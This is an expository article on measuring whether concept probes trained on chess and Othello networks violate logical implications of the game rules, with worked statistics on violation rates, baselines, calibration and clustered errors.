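# Testing whether concept probes in board-game networks obey the logic of the game

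## Concepts, probes and implications on a game board

A concept probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a board position from a neural network's activations, the numbers the network computes while processing that position. Researchers call such a property a concept, for example "the side to move is in check" or "White still has both bishops". Networks that learn to play chess or predict chess moves get no labels for these concepts in training, so when a simple probe can predict a concept from the activations, that is evidence that the network computes something close to it.

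Researchers usually train one probe per concept and report each probe's accuracy. But the rules of the game connect the concepts. If a pawn gives check, for example, the king must be in check. Researchers can therefore also test whether the probes' outputs are consistent with the rules. If the probe for "a pawn gives check" outputs yes and the probe for "in check" outputs no, an observer can tell without looking at the board that at least one of them is wrong.

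Interest in such relations goes back to the idea that understanding a subject means grasping how its parts connect, which takes more than accumulating facts about it. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) start from this assumption in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. The idea also applies to chess networks. On this view, a network whose concepts kept contradicting one another would fall short of understanding, however accurate each concept was on its own.

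### How researchers build a linear probe

Probing for a concept first requires a program that labels positions. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) define a concept as any function that takes a position and returns a number. Their simplest example returns 1 if the player to move has a bishop on each colour of square, and 0 otherwise. They took 100,000 games from the ChessBase archive, computed the value of every concept in every position, removed duplicate positions and drew separate training, validation and test sets from the rest. Some concepts came from the evaluation function of the chess engine Stockfish, and the researchers wrote another 116 themselves, including forks and pins.

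Next they run the network on each position and record the activations at one layer. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, has 20 layers in the main body of its network, with 16,384 activations at the end of each. Write the list of activations as h. A linear probe for a yes-or-no concept then computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where w holds one weight for each activation, b is a constant, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The usual convention is that the probe outputs yes when p is above one half. Training adjusts w and b until p matches the labels as closely as possible. It also penalises large weights, because a probe with 16,384 of them could otherwise fit accidents of a training set that held, for these concepts, between about 50,000 and 100,000 positions.

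The last step is to test the probe on held-out positions, which were not used to fit it. Many concepts are rare, so McGrath and colleagues balanced the data for each yes-or-no concept to contain equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Guessing then scores 50%, and they report the gain over guessing. *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023), which applies the same kind of probe to the open-source chess program Leela Chess Zero, also corrects its scores for guessing.

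Balancing the data is sensible for measuring one concept, but it makes two concepts harder to compare. A probe fitted to data in which half the positions contain a rare pattern will tend to output yes too often on ordinary games. A probe for another concept, fitted to a different balanced sample, will have a different bias. A fair test of the relation between the two concepts has to run both probes on the same held-out positions, which should contain the concepts about as often as real games do.

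A probe can also score high for reasons unrelated to what the network has learned, so researchers add controls. McGrath and colleagues fit the same kind of probe to the network's raw input, to see what the network's own computation adds, and to random target values, to see how well a probe can score when there is no concept to find. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022), which probes a version of AlphaZero that plays the board game Hex, reports selectivity, the difference between accuracy on the real concept and accuracy on a random control. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends such baselines and warns that a probe can find information in the activations that the rest of the network may never use.

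The survey also recommends keeping probes simple, since a complicated probe may compute the concept from other information in the activations. This matters even more when comparing concepts. If one powerful probe calculated "in check" from the squares of the pieces, and another calculated "a pawn gives check" in the same way, their agreement would result from the probes' own calculations rather than from how the network represents the two concepts.

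### Check, pins and legal moves in chess

The labelling program needs exact definitions, most of which come from the Laws of Chess published by FIDE, the international chess federation. A king is in check when at least one enemy piece attacks the king's square. A move is legal when it follows the piece's movement rules and the mover's king is not in check afterwards.

A pin follows from these two definitions. Suppose White has a king on e1 and a rook on e4, Black has a rook on e8 and a king on g8, and it is White's move. The white rook is the only piece between its king and the black rook. It can move to e2, e3, e5, e6 or e7, or capture on e8. It is in an absolute pin because leaving the e-file would expose the king to check, so it cannot move to any of the other seven squares on the fourth rank.

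An absolutely pinned piece may move along the line of the pin, and may capture the pinning piece, but may not leave the line. Moves along the line are legal only if the piece can normally move that way and no other piece is giving check. A pinned knight on e4 would have no legal move, since every knight move leaves the file. If a black knight on f3 also checks the king on e1, the white rook cannot move, because moving along the file would not stop the knight's check.

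A piece pinned to something other than its king may leave the line of the pin. If the first position had the white king on g1 and a white queen on e1, the rook on e4 could make any normal rook move. Leaving the file might lose the queen, so it would usually be a bad move, but it would be legal. A test that treats both kinds of pin as one concept called "pinned" will therefore count some legal moves as violations.

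A pinned piece can also give check. Under the Laws, a piece attacks a square even if moving there would expose its own king, and such an attack on the enemy king is still check. A player might assume otherwise because the pinned piece could not legally carry out the capture. Whoever lists the relations to test therefore has to take them from the rules, since a player's intuition is not always a good guide to those.

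### Flanking and flipping in Othello

Othello has fewer rules. Two players, Black and White, place discs on an 8 × 8 board. According to the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, a move must outflank (researchers mostly write "flank") at least one opposing disc, meaning that the new disc and another of the same colour enclose an unbroken row of the opponent's discs. The row can be horizontal, vertical or diagonal. The player then flips every outflanked disc. Players must move if they can, and otherwise forfeit the turn.

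At the start, White has discs on D4 and E5 and Black has discs on E4 and D5. Black moves first and can choose C4, D3, E6 or F5. If Black plays C4, the white disc on D4 is between black discs on C4 and E4, so it turns black.

Three other squares illustrate illegal first moves for Black. D4 already holds a disc. A1 is empty, but a disc there would flank nothing. C5 is also empty and would flank nothing for Black, but it would be a legal move for White because it encloses the black disc on D5. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) sorts illegal Othello moves along these lines, and some of the relations below come from the overlaps between its classes.

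### Networks that receive the board and networks that receive only moves

The relevant experiments use two kinds of network, which differ in what goes in.

AlphaZero receives the board as a stack of 8 × 8 grids. The first twelve mark the squares of each type of piece for each side, and others record castling rights and whose turn it is. The usual version also includes the seven preceding positions. Leela Chess Zero receives similar input. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes a recent Leela network whose input is 64 tokens, one for each square, each carrying 112 numbers about the present position and the seven before it. Maia-2, a chess transformer that predicts human moves, receives the position and both players' rating categories. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, trained separate probes on it for 172 chess concepts. Another chess transformer, which chooses its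 moves without searching future positions, also takes the current position as input.

Othello-GPT was trained to predict the next move in an Othello game from a list of the previous moves, without being given the board. The version Cao and colleagues study is a transformer with eight layers and 25.3 million parameters, trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. Chess-GPT, its chess counterpart, is a language model that Adam Karvonen trained on the written moves of chess games.

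This difference changes what a contradiction between probes can mean. AlphaZero and Maia-2 receive the location of every piece as input and have to compute only how the pieces bear on one another. A network that receives only moves also has to reconstruct where the pieces are, and it can get that wrong. Suppose the white king is on e4 and Chess-GPT's activations represent a black pawn on d5 when the pawn is really on d6. Probes for "a pawn gives check" and "in check" might then both output yes, and the two outputs would be consistent with each other even though both are wrong.

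### Four relations between concepts

Implication is the basic relation. "A implies B" means that every position with A also has B. A is the antecedent and B is the consequent. In chess, "a pawn gives check" implies "the side to move is in check". The converse is false because a rook or a knight can also give check. In Othello, if a move is illegal only because it is the other player's turn, then it fails to flank for the player who makes it, as with C5 above. A pair of probes violates an implication on a position when the antecedent's probe outputs yes and the consequent's probe outputs no.

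Two concepts are mutually exclusive if they can never both be true. For example, checkmate and stalemate both leave a player without a legal move, but the king is in check only in checkmate. In Othello, a move to an occupied square cannot also be a move to an empty square where it flanks nothing. Mutual exclusion can be written as the implication "A implies not B", which the probes for A and B violate when both output yes.

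Two descriptions are equivalent when they apply to exactly the same positions or moves. In Othello, a move to an empty square is legal if and only if it flips at least one disc. In chess, "the side to move is in check" is equivalent to "an enemy piece attacks the square of that side's king". An equivalence is a pair of implications, one in each direction. Counting violations of each direction separately is useful because a probe that outputs yes too readily will violate one far more often than the other.

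The last relation is a rule that joins several concepts. If the king is in check and the player has no legal move, the position is checkmate. Likewise, if a rook is absolutely pinned on a file and a move takes it off that file, the move is illegal. Checking concepts two at a time will miss violations of these rules. For example, any two of the outputs "in check", "no legal move" and "not checkmate" can be true together (the second and third describe stalemate), but no position makes all three true.

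### Why separate accuracy scores leave the relations untested

In 100 positions where a pawn gives check, the pawn-check probe and the check probe should both output yes. If each outputs no on five of them, each is 95% accurate on this set. If they fail on the same five positions, they never contradict each other. If their errors don't overlap, the pawn-check probe outputs yes and the check probe outputs no on five positions, which is a contradiction. Accuracy is the same in both cases because it doesn't record which positions each probe gets wrong.

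Nothing in the probes' training favours errors that are consistent with each other either. Jiao and colleagues, for instance, fit a separate probe for each concept and minimise a loss that compares its output only with the labels for that concept, so contradicting another probe does not increase the loss.

Linear probes can in principle contradict each other for almost any pair of concepts linked by an implication. Each probe divides the space of possible activations with a flat boundary, with yes on one side and no on the other. For an implication to hold throughout that space, the yes side of the antecedent's probe must lie wholly inside the yes side of the consequent's probe. This is possible only if the two boundaries are parallel, and separately fitted probes are hardly ever exactly parallel. So there is nearly always a region where the probes violate the implication, and the only way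 to find out whether the activations of real positions fall in it is to run both probes on those positions and count the violations.

Researchers have published accuracy scores for large sets of separately trained chess probes, and experiments on board state and rule violations in Othello. However, no published study appears to report how often the outputs of such a set of chess probes violate the implications of the rules.

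## Counting violations of one implication, with a pawn check as the example

To test whether two probes satisfy the implication from "a pawn gives check" to "the side to move is in check", a researcher needs labels for both concepts. Neither is among the 172 concepts that Jiao and colleagues probed in Maia-2, so the researcher would have to write a program to label positions for both.

The labelling program finds the king of the side to move and lists the enemy pieces that attack its square. The label "in check" is 1 if the list contains any piece, and "a pawn gives check" is 1 if it contains a pawn. Otherwise, each label is 0. Suppose the white king is on g1 and it is White's move. A black pawn on f2 makes both labels 1, because black pawns capture diagonally down the board. A black knight on f3 makes only "in check" 1. A black pawn on g2, directly in front of the king, attacks f1 and h1,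 so both labels are 0, though a weak pawn-check probe could easily get this position wrong. If a pawn captures its way off a file and gives check together with a rook behind it, that also counts as a pawn check.

Every position now belongs to one of three groups: pawn checks, checks by other pieces only, and positions without check. If any position is labelled as a pawn check but not as a check, the labelling program has a bug.

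A violation occurs when the pawn-check probe outputs yes and the check probe outputs no, so finding one requires no labels. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses such contradictions to test models in cases where nobody knows the right answer, such as a chess engine's evaluation of a difficult position. A contradiction alone doesn't show which output is wrong, but labels are available for chess concepts, so a researcher can look up which probe made the mistake.

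### Violations per position and violations per yes

Let N be the number of positions, F the number on which the pawn-check probe outputs yes (its firings), and V the number of violations. Then:

violation rate = V / N

conditional violation rate = V / F

In *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019) defined both measures for language models that judge whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. They call the measures global and conditional violation. One of their rules is that if P contradicts H, then H contradicts P. A BERT model trained for this task broke the rule on 18.1% of 100,000 sentence pairs, and on 59.6% of the pairs that it judged contradictory in at least one order. For rules that link three sentences, the two rates were 4.5% and 14.8%.

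The gap is much wider for a concept as rare as a pawn check. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that pawn checks make up 2% of positions and checks of every kind make up 8%. The pawn-check probe outputs yes on 95% of pawn checks and on 1% of other positions. The check probe outputs yes on 97% of checks, whichever piece gives them, and on 2% of positions without check. Suppose also that the two probes' errors are independent within each of three groups: pawn checks, other checks and positions without check. A million positions then divide as follows.

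| True state of the position | Positions | Pawn check yes, check yes | Pawn check yes, check no (violation) | Pawn check no, check yes | Pawn check no, check no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn check | 20,000 | 18,430 | 570 | 970 | 30 |
| Check by other pieces only | 60,000 | 582 | 18 | 57,618 | 1,782 |
| No check | 920,000 | 184 | 9,016 | 18,216 | 892,584 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 19,196 | 9,604 | 76,804 | 894,396 |

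The largest number of violations comes from the 920,000 positions without check. The pawn-check probe outputs yes on 1% of them, which is 9,200. The check probe correctly outputs no on 98% of those 9,200, which gives 9,016 violations.

There are 9,604 violations in total, or 0.96% of positions. But the pawn-check probe outputs yes only 28,800 times, so 33% of its yes outputs are violations. This is the conditional violation rate. Both probes look excellent on their own, with accuracies of 98.9% for the pawn-check probe and 97.9% for the check probe.

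The conditional rate is about a third because pawn checks are rare. The pawn-check probe correctly outputs yes on 19,000 positions, but a 1% false-alarm rate over the 980,000 positions without a pawn check produces another 9,800 yes outputs that are wrong. So 34% of its yes outputs are false alarms, and on nearly all of these the check probe correctly outputs no. In this example, the conditional rate mostly measures how often the pawn-check probe is wrong when it outputs yes.

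### Vacuous satisfaction

In logic, "A implies B" is true whenever A is false. So when the pawn-check probe outputs no, the position counts as satisfying the implication, whatever the check probe outputs. The pawn-check probe outputs no on 97% of the positions in the example, which is why the violation rate over all positions looks so small.

A useless probe can get a perfect score this way. If the pawn-check probe always output no, it would be 98% accurate and would never violate the implication. Its conditional rate would be zero divided by zero, so the researcher would at least see that there was nothing to test. In a less extreme case, the probe might output yes a tenth as often in every group, on 9.5% of pawn checks and 0.1% of other positions. The violation rate would then fall from 0.96% to 0.096%, an apparent tenfold improvement, while the conditional rate stayed at 33%.

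Vacuous satisfaction is a known problem in training networks to obey logical rules. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, report that existing training methods tend to produce it. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, give an example with handwritten digits, in which a network gets no labelled examples of the digit 6, only the rule that if an image turned upside down is a 9, the original is a 6. The network can satisfy the rule by never classifying a turned image as a 9, without learning what a 6 looks like. Concept probes aren't trained on the implication, so training doesn't push them towards this shortcut. They satisfy the implication vacuously because its antecedent is rarely true.

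An August 2026 paper on language models contains a formula with the same weakness. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, treat a model as a mixture of possible "worlds", each of which makes statements true or false and has a probability. They define the probability that statement f entails statement g as

1 − (total probability of the worlds in which f is true and g is false)

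For the two probes, each of the N sampled positions is a world with probability 1/N, f is "the pawn-check probe outputs yes", and g is "the check probe outputs yes". The formula gives one minus the violation rate, or 99.04% in the invented example. Counting only the positions where the pawn-check probe outputs yes gives 67%. Because the formula sums over all worlds, a statement f that is never true entails everything with probability 1. Wu and colleagues offer the formula only as motivation. They call direct estimation of the probabilities ill-defined for a language model, so they measure how stable its answers are when the surrounding text changes. With probes, a researcher can estimate the probabilities directly by counting sampled positions.

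The conditional measure is already in use for features that networks learn without labels. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) study sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as a small number of active features chosen from a large set. For a general feature such as "tennis" and a specific one such as "tennis racket", they compute how often the general feature is active when the specific one is, which equals one minus the conditional violation rate. For most of the autoencoders, though, they chose pairs with high values of this same probability in a separate part of the data, so high scores partly result from the selection. In chess the rules determine the pairs, so pairs that score badly are not filtered out.

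Conditioning on the antecedent doesn't stop every inaccurate probe from scoring well. A check probe that always output yes would produce no violations on either measure, although it would be wrong on 92% of positions. A conditional violation rate therefore needs to be reported with the number of firings and both probes' miss and false-alarm rates.

### Every violation contains an error

A position is a violation when the pawn-check probe outputs yes and the check probe outputs no. If both probes were right, a pawn would be giving check to a side that is not in check. The rules of chess exclude that, so at least one probe must be wrong.

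It follows that the violations are all among the positions on which the pawn-check probe errs or the check probe errs. If e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates, then

violation rate ≤ e₁ + e₂

In the example, the error rates are 1.08% and 2.08%, so violations can't exceed 3.16% of positions. The limit on the conditional rate is 3.16% divided by 2.88%, the share of positions on which the pawn-check probe outputs yes. This limit is more than 100%. So when the antecedent is rare, high accuracy may not limit the conditional rate at all, even though it keeps the violation rate low.

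A violation means that at least one probe is wrong, but the converse is false because many errors cause no violation. There are nine ways for at least one probe to be wrong.

| True state | Error | Violation? |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn check | Only the check probe misses it | Yes |
| Pawn check | Only the pawn-check probe misses it | No |
| Pawn check | Both probes miss it | No |
| Check by other pieces only | Only the pawn-check probe gives a false alarm | No |
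| Check by other pieces only | Only the check probe misses it | No |
| Check by other pieces only | The pawn-check probe gives a false alarm and the check probe misses the check | Yes |
| No check | Only the pawn-check probe gives a false alarm | Yes |
| No check | Only the check probe gives a false alarm | No |
| No check | Both probes give a false alarm | No |

Every violation involves a false alarm by the pawn-check probe, a miss by the check probe, or both. The sum of those two error rates is therefore a tighter upper limit on the violation rate. In the example, it is 0.98% + 0.24% = 1.22% of positions. The most common error in the example, a false alarm by the check probe alone, never violates the implication. Of the 31,368 positions with some error, 9,604 are violations, a little under a third.

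In practice, too, more consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) found this in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* when they asked language models for the probabilities of logically related events, although the strength of the link varied with the logical rule. They then built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove contradictions. It became more consistent on the rules they had optimised for, but no more accurate. A good consistency score can therefore come from accurate forecasts or from adjusting the outputs.

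Two perfect probes make no errors, so they never violate the implication, even if the network's activations hold the two concepts in separate places with no connection between them. The violation count therefore adds information beyond the accuracies, about how the probes share their errors, only when the probes are imperfect.

In the invented example, all 9,200 of the pawn-check probe's false alarms on positions without check could fall among the check probe's 18,400 false alarms, with every error rate and both accuracies unchanged. Only 588 violations would then remain, and the conditional rate would drop from 33% to 2%.

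A perfect check probe would help much less. It would output no on all 9,200 of those false alarms, so the conditional rate would be 32%. A check probe that makes mistakes on the same positions as the pawn-check probe can therefore produce far fewer violations than a perfect one.

### The independent-error baseline

Since the conditional rate depends so heavily on the error rates, a researcher needs to know what it would be if the probes erred independently. For each of the three groups, let π be the group's share of positions, a the share of the group on which the pawn-check probe outputs yes, and b the share on which the check probe outputs no. The baseline is then

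expected violation rate = sum of π × a × b over the three groups

Dividing by the sum of π × a gives the expected conditional rate. This method gives the 0.96% and 33% in the example. The observed violation rate is lower than expected when the two probes tend to output yes on the same positions within the groups, and higher when one tends to output yes where the other outputs no.

The rates must be measured separately for each group. Suppose the check probe detects 97% of all checks, but misses 9% of pawn checks and only 1% of the others. This is plausible because pawn checks are a minority of its positive examples. The expected conditional rate then rises from 33% to 37%. A researcher who used the overall miss rate of 3% would mistake the extra four percentage points for a sign that the errors clash.

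Researchers who compare image classifiers with human observers use a similar correction. Two observers who are each 95% accurate and err independently will both be right or both be wrong on 90.5% of images, as *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) calculates, so a high overlap mostly restates their accuracy. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) removes this part with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap)

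which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. For the two chess probes, κ is close to 0 with independent errors and about 0.58 when the pawn-check probe's false alarms on positions without check all coincide with those of the check probe.

But κ can't replace the count of violations, because it ignores the direction of the errors. If both probes are wrong on a knight check, the pawn-check probe outputs yes and the check probe outputs no, which is a violation. These shared errors also raise κ. κ has another limitation at high accuracy. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) proves that it is always 0 when one of the two classifiers is perfect, however bad the other is.

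The baseline in the example is close to the worst possible score. With the same error rates, the conditional rate can be anywhere from 0 to 36%, depending on which positions the errors fall on, and the baseline, which assumes independent errors, is 33%. The check probe already outputs "no" on nearly every position without check, so the errors can't cause many more violations than they would by chance. A result slightly above the baseline could therefore be almost as bad as these accuracies allow. Reporting the possible range next to the baseline would show this.

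A result below the baseline is harder to interpret because independent errors are rare. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) reports on two agents in an automated triage system that were wrong on 19.3% and 19.7% of 82,332 cases. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on 3.8% of cases, but both were wrong on 13.4%. More than half of the system's errors occurred when the agents agreed, so monitoring disagreements would miss them. Counting violations likewise misses positions on which both probes give a false alarm. Language models made by different companies also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models were both wrong, nearly every pair gave the same wrong answer more often than chance, and accurate models did so more than inaccurate ones.

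Errors can coincide because some cases are harder than others. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), all 32 language models disagreed with the human label on 38 items of one dataset. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be far below one. The paper points out that differences in difficulty could produce this clustering, so the clustering doesn't establish that the models share a flaw.

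Differences in difficulty between positions can alone push the pawn-check score below its baseline. Suppose all the false alarms on positions without check occur in the hardest tenth of those positions, where the pawn-check probe has a false-alarm rate of 10% and the check probe 20%. The average rates are still 1% and 2%, but the conditional rate falls from 33% to 28%, even if the errors are independent within the hard tenth. This difference would be statistically clear in a large sample, but a few confusing positions would be enough to produce it.

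A researcher could therefore get a better baseline by splitting the positions further, for instance by the number of pieces on the board or by whether an enemy pawn stands next to the king, and calculating the expected violations within each group. If the observed rate is still well below this baseline, the kinds of difficulty measured can't explain the gap. It would still be unclear what the shared errors mean for the network's understanding.

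### A graded score

Counting yes and no discards the probabilities behind them. If the pawn-check probe gives 0.52 and the check probe 0.48, the position is a violation, though a barely noticeable one. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.55, it isn't a violation, although the pawn-check probe is nearly certain of a pawn check while the check probe is close to undecided about whether there is any check. For probabilities, the implication requires that a pawn check is never more probable than a check. The graded score measures how far the probes fall short:

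graded violation = max(0, p_antecedent − p_consequent)

The expression max(0, a − b) is 0.04 in the first case and 0.40 in the second. It can also be derived from fuzzy logic, which allows degrees of truth between 0 and 1. One standard version, which Li and colleagues list among their options for turning rules into training losses, gives "A implies B" the degree of truth min(1, 1 − a + b). Subtracting this from 1 gives max(0, a − b).

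Vacuous satisfaction affects the graded score averaged over all positions, just as it affects the violation rate, because the pawn-check probability is close to 0 in nearly every position. We propose dividing the sum of the graded violations by the sum of the pawn-check probabilities. When all the probabilities are 0 or 1, this equals the conditional violation rate.

There is a further objection to scores of this type. A drop from 0.55 to 0.45 and a drop from 0.11 to 0.01 both score 0.10, yet in the second case one probe makes a check eleven times less likely than the other makes a pawn check. Paleka and colleagues criticise linear scores for treating such cases alike. They propose measuring a contradiction by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the stated probabilities, with prices set by a standard logarithmic rule. Applied to an implication with p for the antecedent,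 q for the consequent and p greater than q, their method gives

−2 × ln(√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)))

For 0.55 and 0.45 this is about 0.010, and for 0.11 and 0.01 it is about 0.057, nearly six times as much. This gap matters for pawn checks because many of the probabilities are close to 0. The simple difference is still easier to read, and a researcher who reports it could add the betting score to see whether the conclusion changes.

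### Thresholds and calibration

The score depends on the probes' thresholds, which are usually set to one half by convention. Suppose that raising the pawn-check probe's threshold reduces its detection of pawn checks from 95% to 80% and its false alarms from 1% to 0.1% (these numbers are also invented). If the probes' errors are independent, the conditional violation rate falls from 33% to 8%, even though the network and the weights of both probes are unchanged. Lowering the check probe's threshold would also reduce violations, but it would cause more false alarms.

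The cut-off for counting a violation can make the same program look badly inconsistent or almost perfectly consistent, as results for the chess program Leela Chess Zero show. The program evaluates positions on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and its evaluation should hardly change after it plays the move it considers best. Fluri and colleagues tested 400,000 positions and found that the evaluation changed by more than 0.05 in 19.5% of them, by more than 0.1 in 2.6%, and by more than 0.5 in 0.03%.

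A researcher should therefore choose the thresholds before looking at the violations. One reasonable rule is to set each threshold on separate validation positions so that the probe outputs yes as often as the concept occurs, which would be 2% and 8% in the example. The researcher could also report the conditional rate over a range of thresholds, with the independent-error baseline at each one.

The graded score needs no threshold, but the probes must be calibrated. A probe is calibrated if, for example, the concept is present in about 30% of the positions to which it gives a probability of 0.3. If the pawn-check probe's probabilities are all too high, as they tend to be after training on a balanced sample, that alone will make the difference between the probes positive on many positions. Using ordinary positions to refit the conversion from probe score to probability can correct this.

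Calibration removes one source of graded violations, but two calibrated probes can still contradict each other. In the example, 8% of positions are checks, so a check probe that gave 0.08 on every position would be calibrated but useless. The pawn-check probe would give a higher probability than the check probe on every pawn check it detected with confidence.

### Positions from the same game

Successive positions in a game share most of their pieces. If a black pawn on g2, in front of the white king, triggers a false alarm after Black's twentieth move, it may do so again after Black's next move, and the two violations are hardly separate evidence. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the same problem in language-model tests that ask several questions about one passage. Treating the answers as independent makes the error bars too narrow. Clustered standard errors correct this by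 allowing for correlation within each group of questions. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017) explains that clustering is right when researchers sample groups first and then units within them, such as games from a database and then positions from those games.

For the conditional violation rate r, let f be the number of firings in a game and v the number of violations. The clustered standard error is approximately

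√(sum over games of (v − r × f)²) / F

If 300 of 900 firings are violations, r is 33%. If the firings are all independent, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points. If they instead come from 300 games, three from each, and in every game either all three are violations or none is, the standard error is 2.7 points, the same as for 300 independent firings. The 95% interval around r widens from about ±3 points to ±5.

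Resampling whole games at random many times gives an interval without the formula. The researcher can calculate the observed rate and the baseline in each resample to get an interval for their ratio. *Harnessing Disagreement* resamples cases in this way and reports that joint errors were 3.53 times as frequent as independence predicts, with an interval from 3.50 to 3.59. Resampling single chess positions would repeat the mistake of treating them as independent.

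If a researcher splits the data into training and test sets position by position, positions from the same game can end up in both. The probe could then be tested on near-copies of its training positions, which would make its errors and violations look rarer than they are. Assigning each whole game to one set avoids this.

The score also applies only to the kind of position in the sample. Fluri and colleagues used a search algorithm to look for positions on which Leela Chess Zero gave inconsistent outputs, and found up to nine times as many failures as with random sampling. A probe's violation rate could likewise be low on ordinary games but high on unusual positions.

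Sometimes a test finds no violations at all. This doesn't show that the true rate is zero. If the true conditional rate is r, the chance of seeing no violation in n independent firings is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for r gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the exact formula for small medical trials in which no patient is harmed, and warn that such a trial does not prove the treatment harmless.

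Here n is the number of firings, because the other positions don't test the implication. If 10,000 positions contain 288 firings and no violation, the violation rate among firings could still be about 1%. Showing that it is below 1% would take 299 independent firings with no violation. At the example's firing rate, that means about 10,400 positions, each from a different game. Taking many positions per game would be quicker, but a cautious researcher would then count each game with a firing only once.

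## Scoring many implications at once in AlphaZero and Maia-2

The rule about pawn checks tests only two probes. A larger test needs a network with probes for many related concepts. Two studies include suitable lists of concepts, one for AlphaZero and one for Maia-2.

### What the two studies found

In their 2021 study of AlphaZero, McGrath and colleagues trained the network for a million steps. They used 93 concepts from Stockfish 8, such as material, mobility and king safety, as well as 116 of their own. They fitted probes at every layer of copies of the network saved at different points in training. This showed where in the network and when in training a linear probe could predict each concept.

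From 64,000 training steps onwards, probes after layer 10 explained more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. Many concepts became easier to predict from about 32,000 steps. Probes for check and for queen captures improved over the first few layers, while probes for a threat of mate in one kept improving throughout the network. Probes for Stockfish's threat score were most accurate at an early layer and then became much less accurate, so the later layers either drop that information or store it in a form that a linear probe can't read. Some concepts, many of them about pawns, were hard to predict at any layer. A second training run produced similar maps.

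One probe may therefore work best in a layer where another works badly. To test an implication, a researcher should fit both probes to the same layer of the same saved network. The researcher could also count violations at every layer to see where they become rarer.

The penalty on large weights can also cause violations. McGrath and colleagues imagine a network that marks the enemy queen's square whenever the queen can be captured. A heavily penalised probe might use only the squares where this happens most often. It would then miss a capturable queen on an unusual square and could contradict a probe for a related concept, even though the network had the information.

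Jiao and colleagues asked whether Maia-2 plays badly at low rating settings because its activations then contain less chess knowledge. They fitted a probe for each of 172 concepts at each of 11 rating settings, after each of the network's two transformer blocks, for 3,784 probes in all. Mean accuracy was 96.0% after the first block and 95.9% after the second. Accuracy hardly changed with the rating setting, and its standard deviation across settings averaged 0.57 percentage points per concept. Probes fitted at one setting also worked at the others, with a mean accuracy of about 95.5%.

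Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the output layer, which turns the final activations into moves, using positions where Maia-2 blunders at low ratings but finds the best move at high ones. In the lowest rating band, below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. The activations at low ratings therefore already contained most of the information needed to find these moves. Each retrained layer specialised in one concept, though, and on positions chosen for other concepts it did worse on average than the original layer in every band except the lowest.

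Neither study measured whether probes for different concepts agree with each other. The Maia-2 transfer test comes closest, but it compares probes for the same concept at different ratings. Other work on chess probes also appears to report accuracy one concept at a time. *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (2022) probes two chess-playing agents for four concepts. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) trains probes for six strategic concepts on standard chess and finds that they are less accurate on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns.

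### Rules that follow from the concept lists

The table lists proposed rules to test, all of which follow from the definitions in the two studies. An arrow means "implies". The third column gives the number of separate rules in each row, since many concepts have one version per side or per square.

| Network | Rule | Rules | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Protected passed pawn → passed pawn | 2 | Nothing: the first definition includes the second |
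| AlphaZero | Passed pawns on adjacent files → passed pawn | 2 | Nothing, for the same reason |
| AlphaZero | Passed a- or h-pawn, with a bishop of the promotion square's colour → passed pawn | 2 | Nothing, for the same reason |
| AlphaZero | Pawn on the seventh rank → passed pawn | 2 | The program counts ranks from each side's own end of the board |
| AlphaZero | Isolated d-pawn → isolated pawn | 2 | Both labels use the same meaning of "isolated" |
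| AlphaZero | Opponent threatens mate in one → opponent has a checking move | 1 | Both labels treat positions where the side to move is already in check in the same way |
| AlphaZero | Next move in the game captures on a square → side to move can capture on that square | 8 | Both labels treat en passant in the same way |
| AlphaZero | Next move captures on one square excludes next move captures on another | 28 | Nothing: a move captures at most one piece |
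| AlphaZero and Maia-2 | Opponent's rook forks two pieces → opponent can capture a queen | 1 each | The program lets the opponent "move" even when the other king is in check |
| Maia-2 | Threatened enemy piece on a square excludes threatened piece of one's own on that square | 64 | Both labels name squares from the same side of the board |
| Maia-2 | A side can capture on a square excludes that side having a threatened piece there | 16 | As above |

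A passed pawn has no enemy pawn ahead of it on its own file or a neighbouring one. A rook or knight in front of it makes no difference. A pawn on the seventh rank is always passed because only the eighth rank is ahead of it, and pawns never stand there.

En passant is a problem because the capturing pawn does not land on the captured pawn's square. The AlphaZero list includes g5 and b5, where a pawn can stand just before an en passant capture. If one label uses the captured pawn's square and the other uses the landing square, the labels themselves will break the rule.

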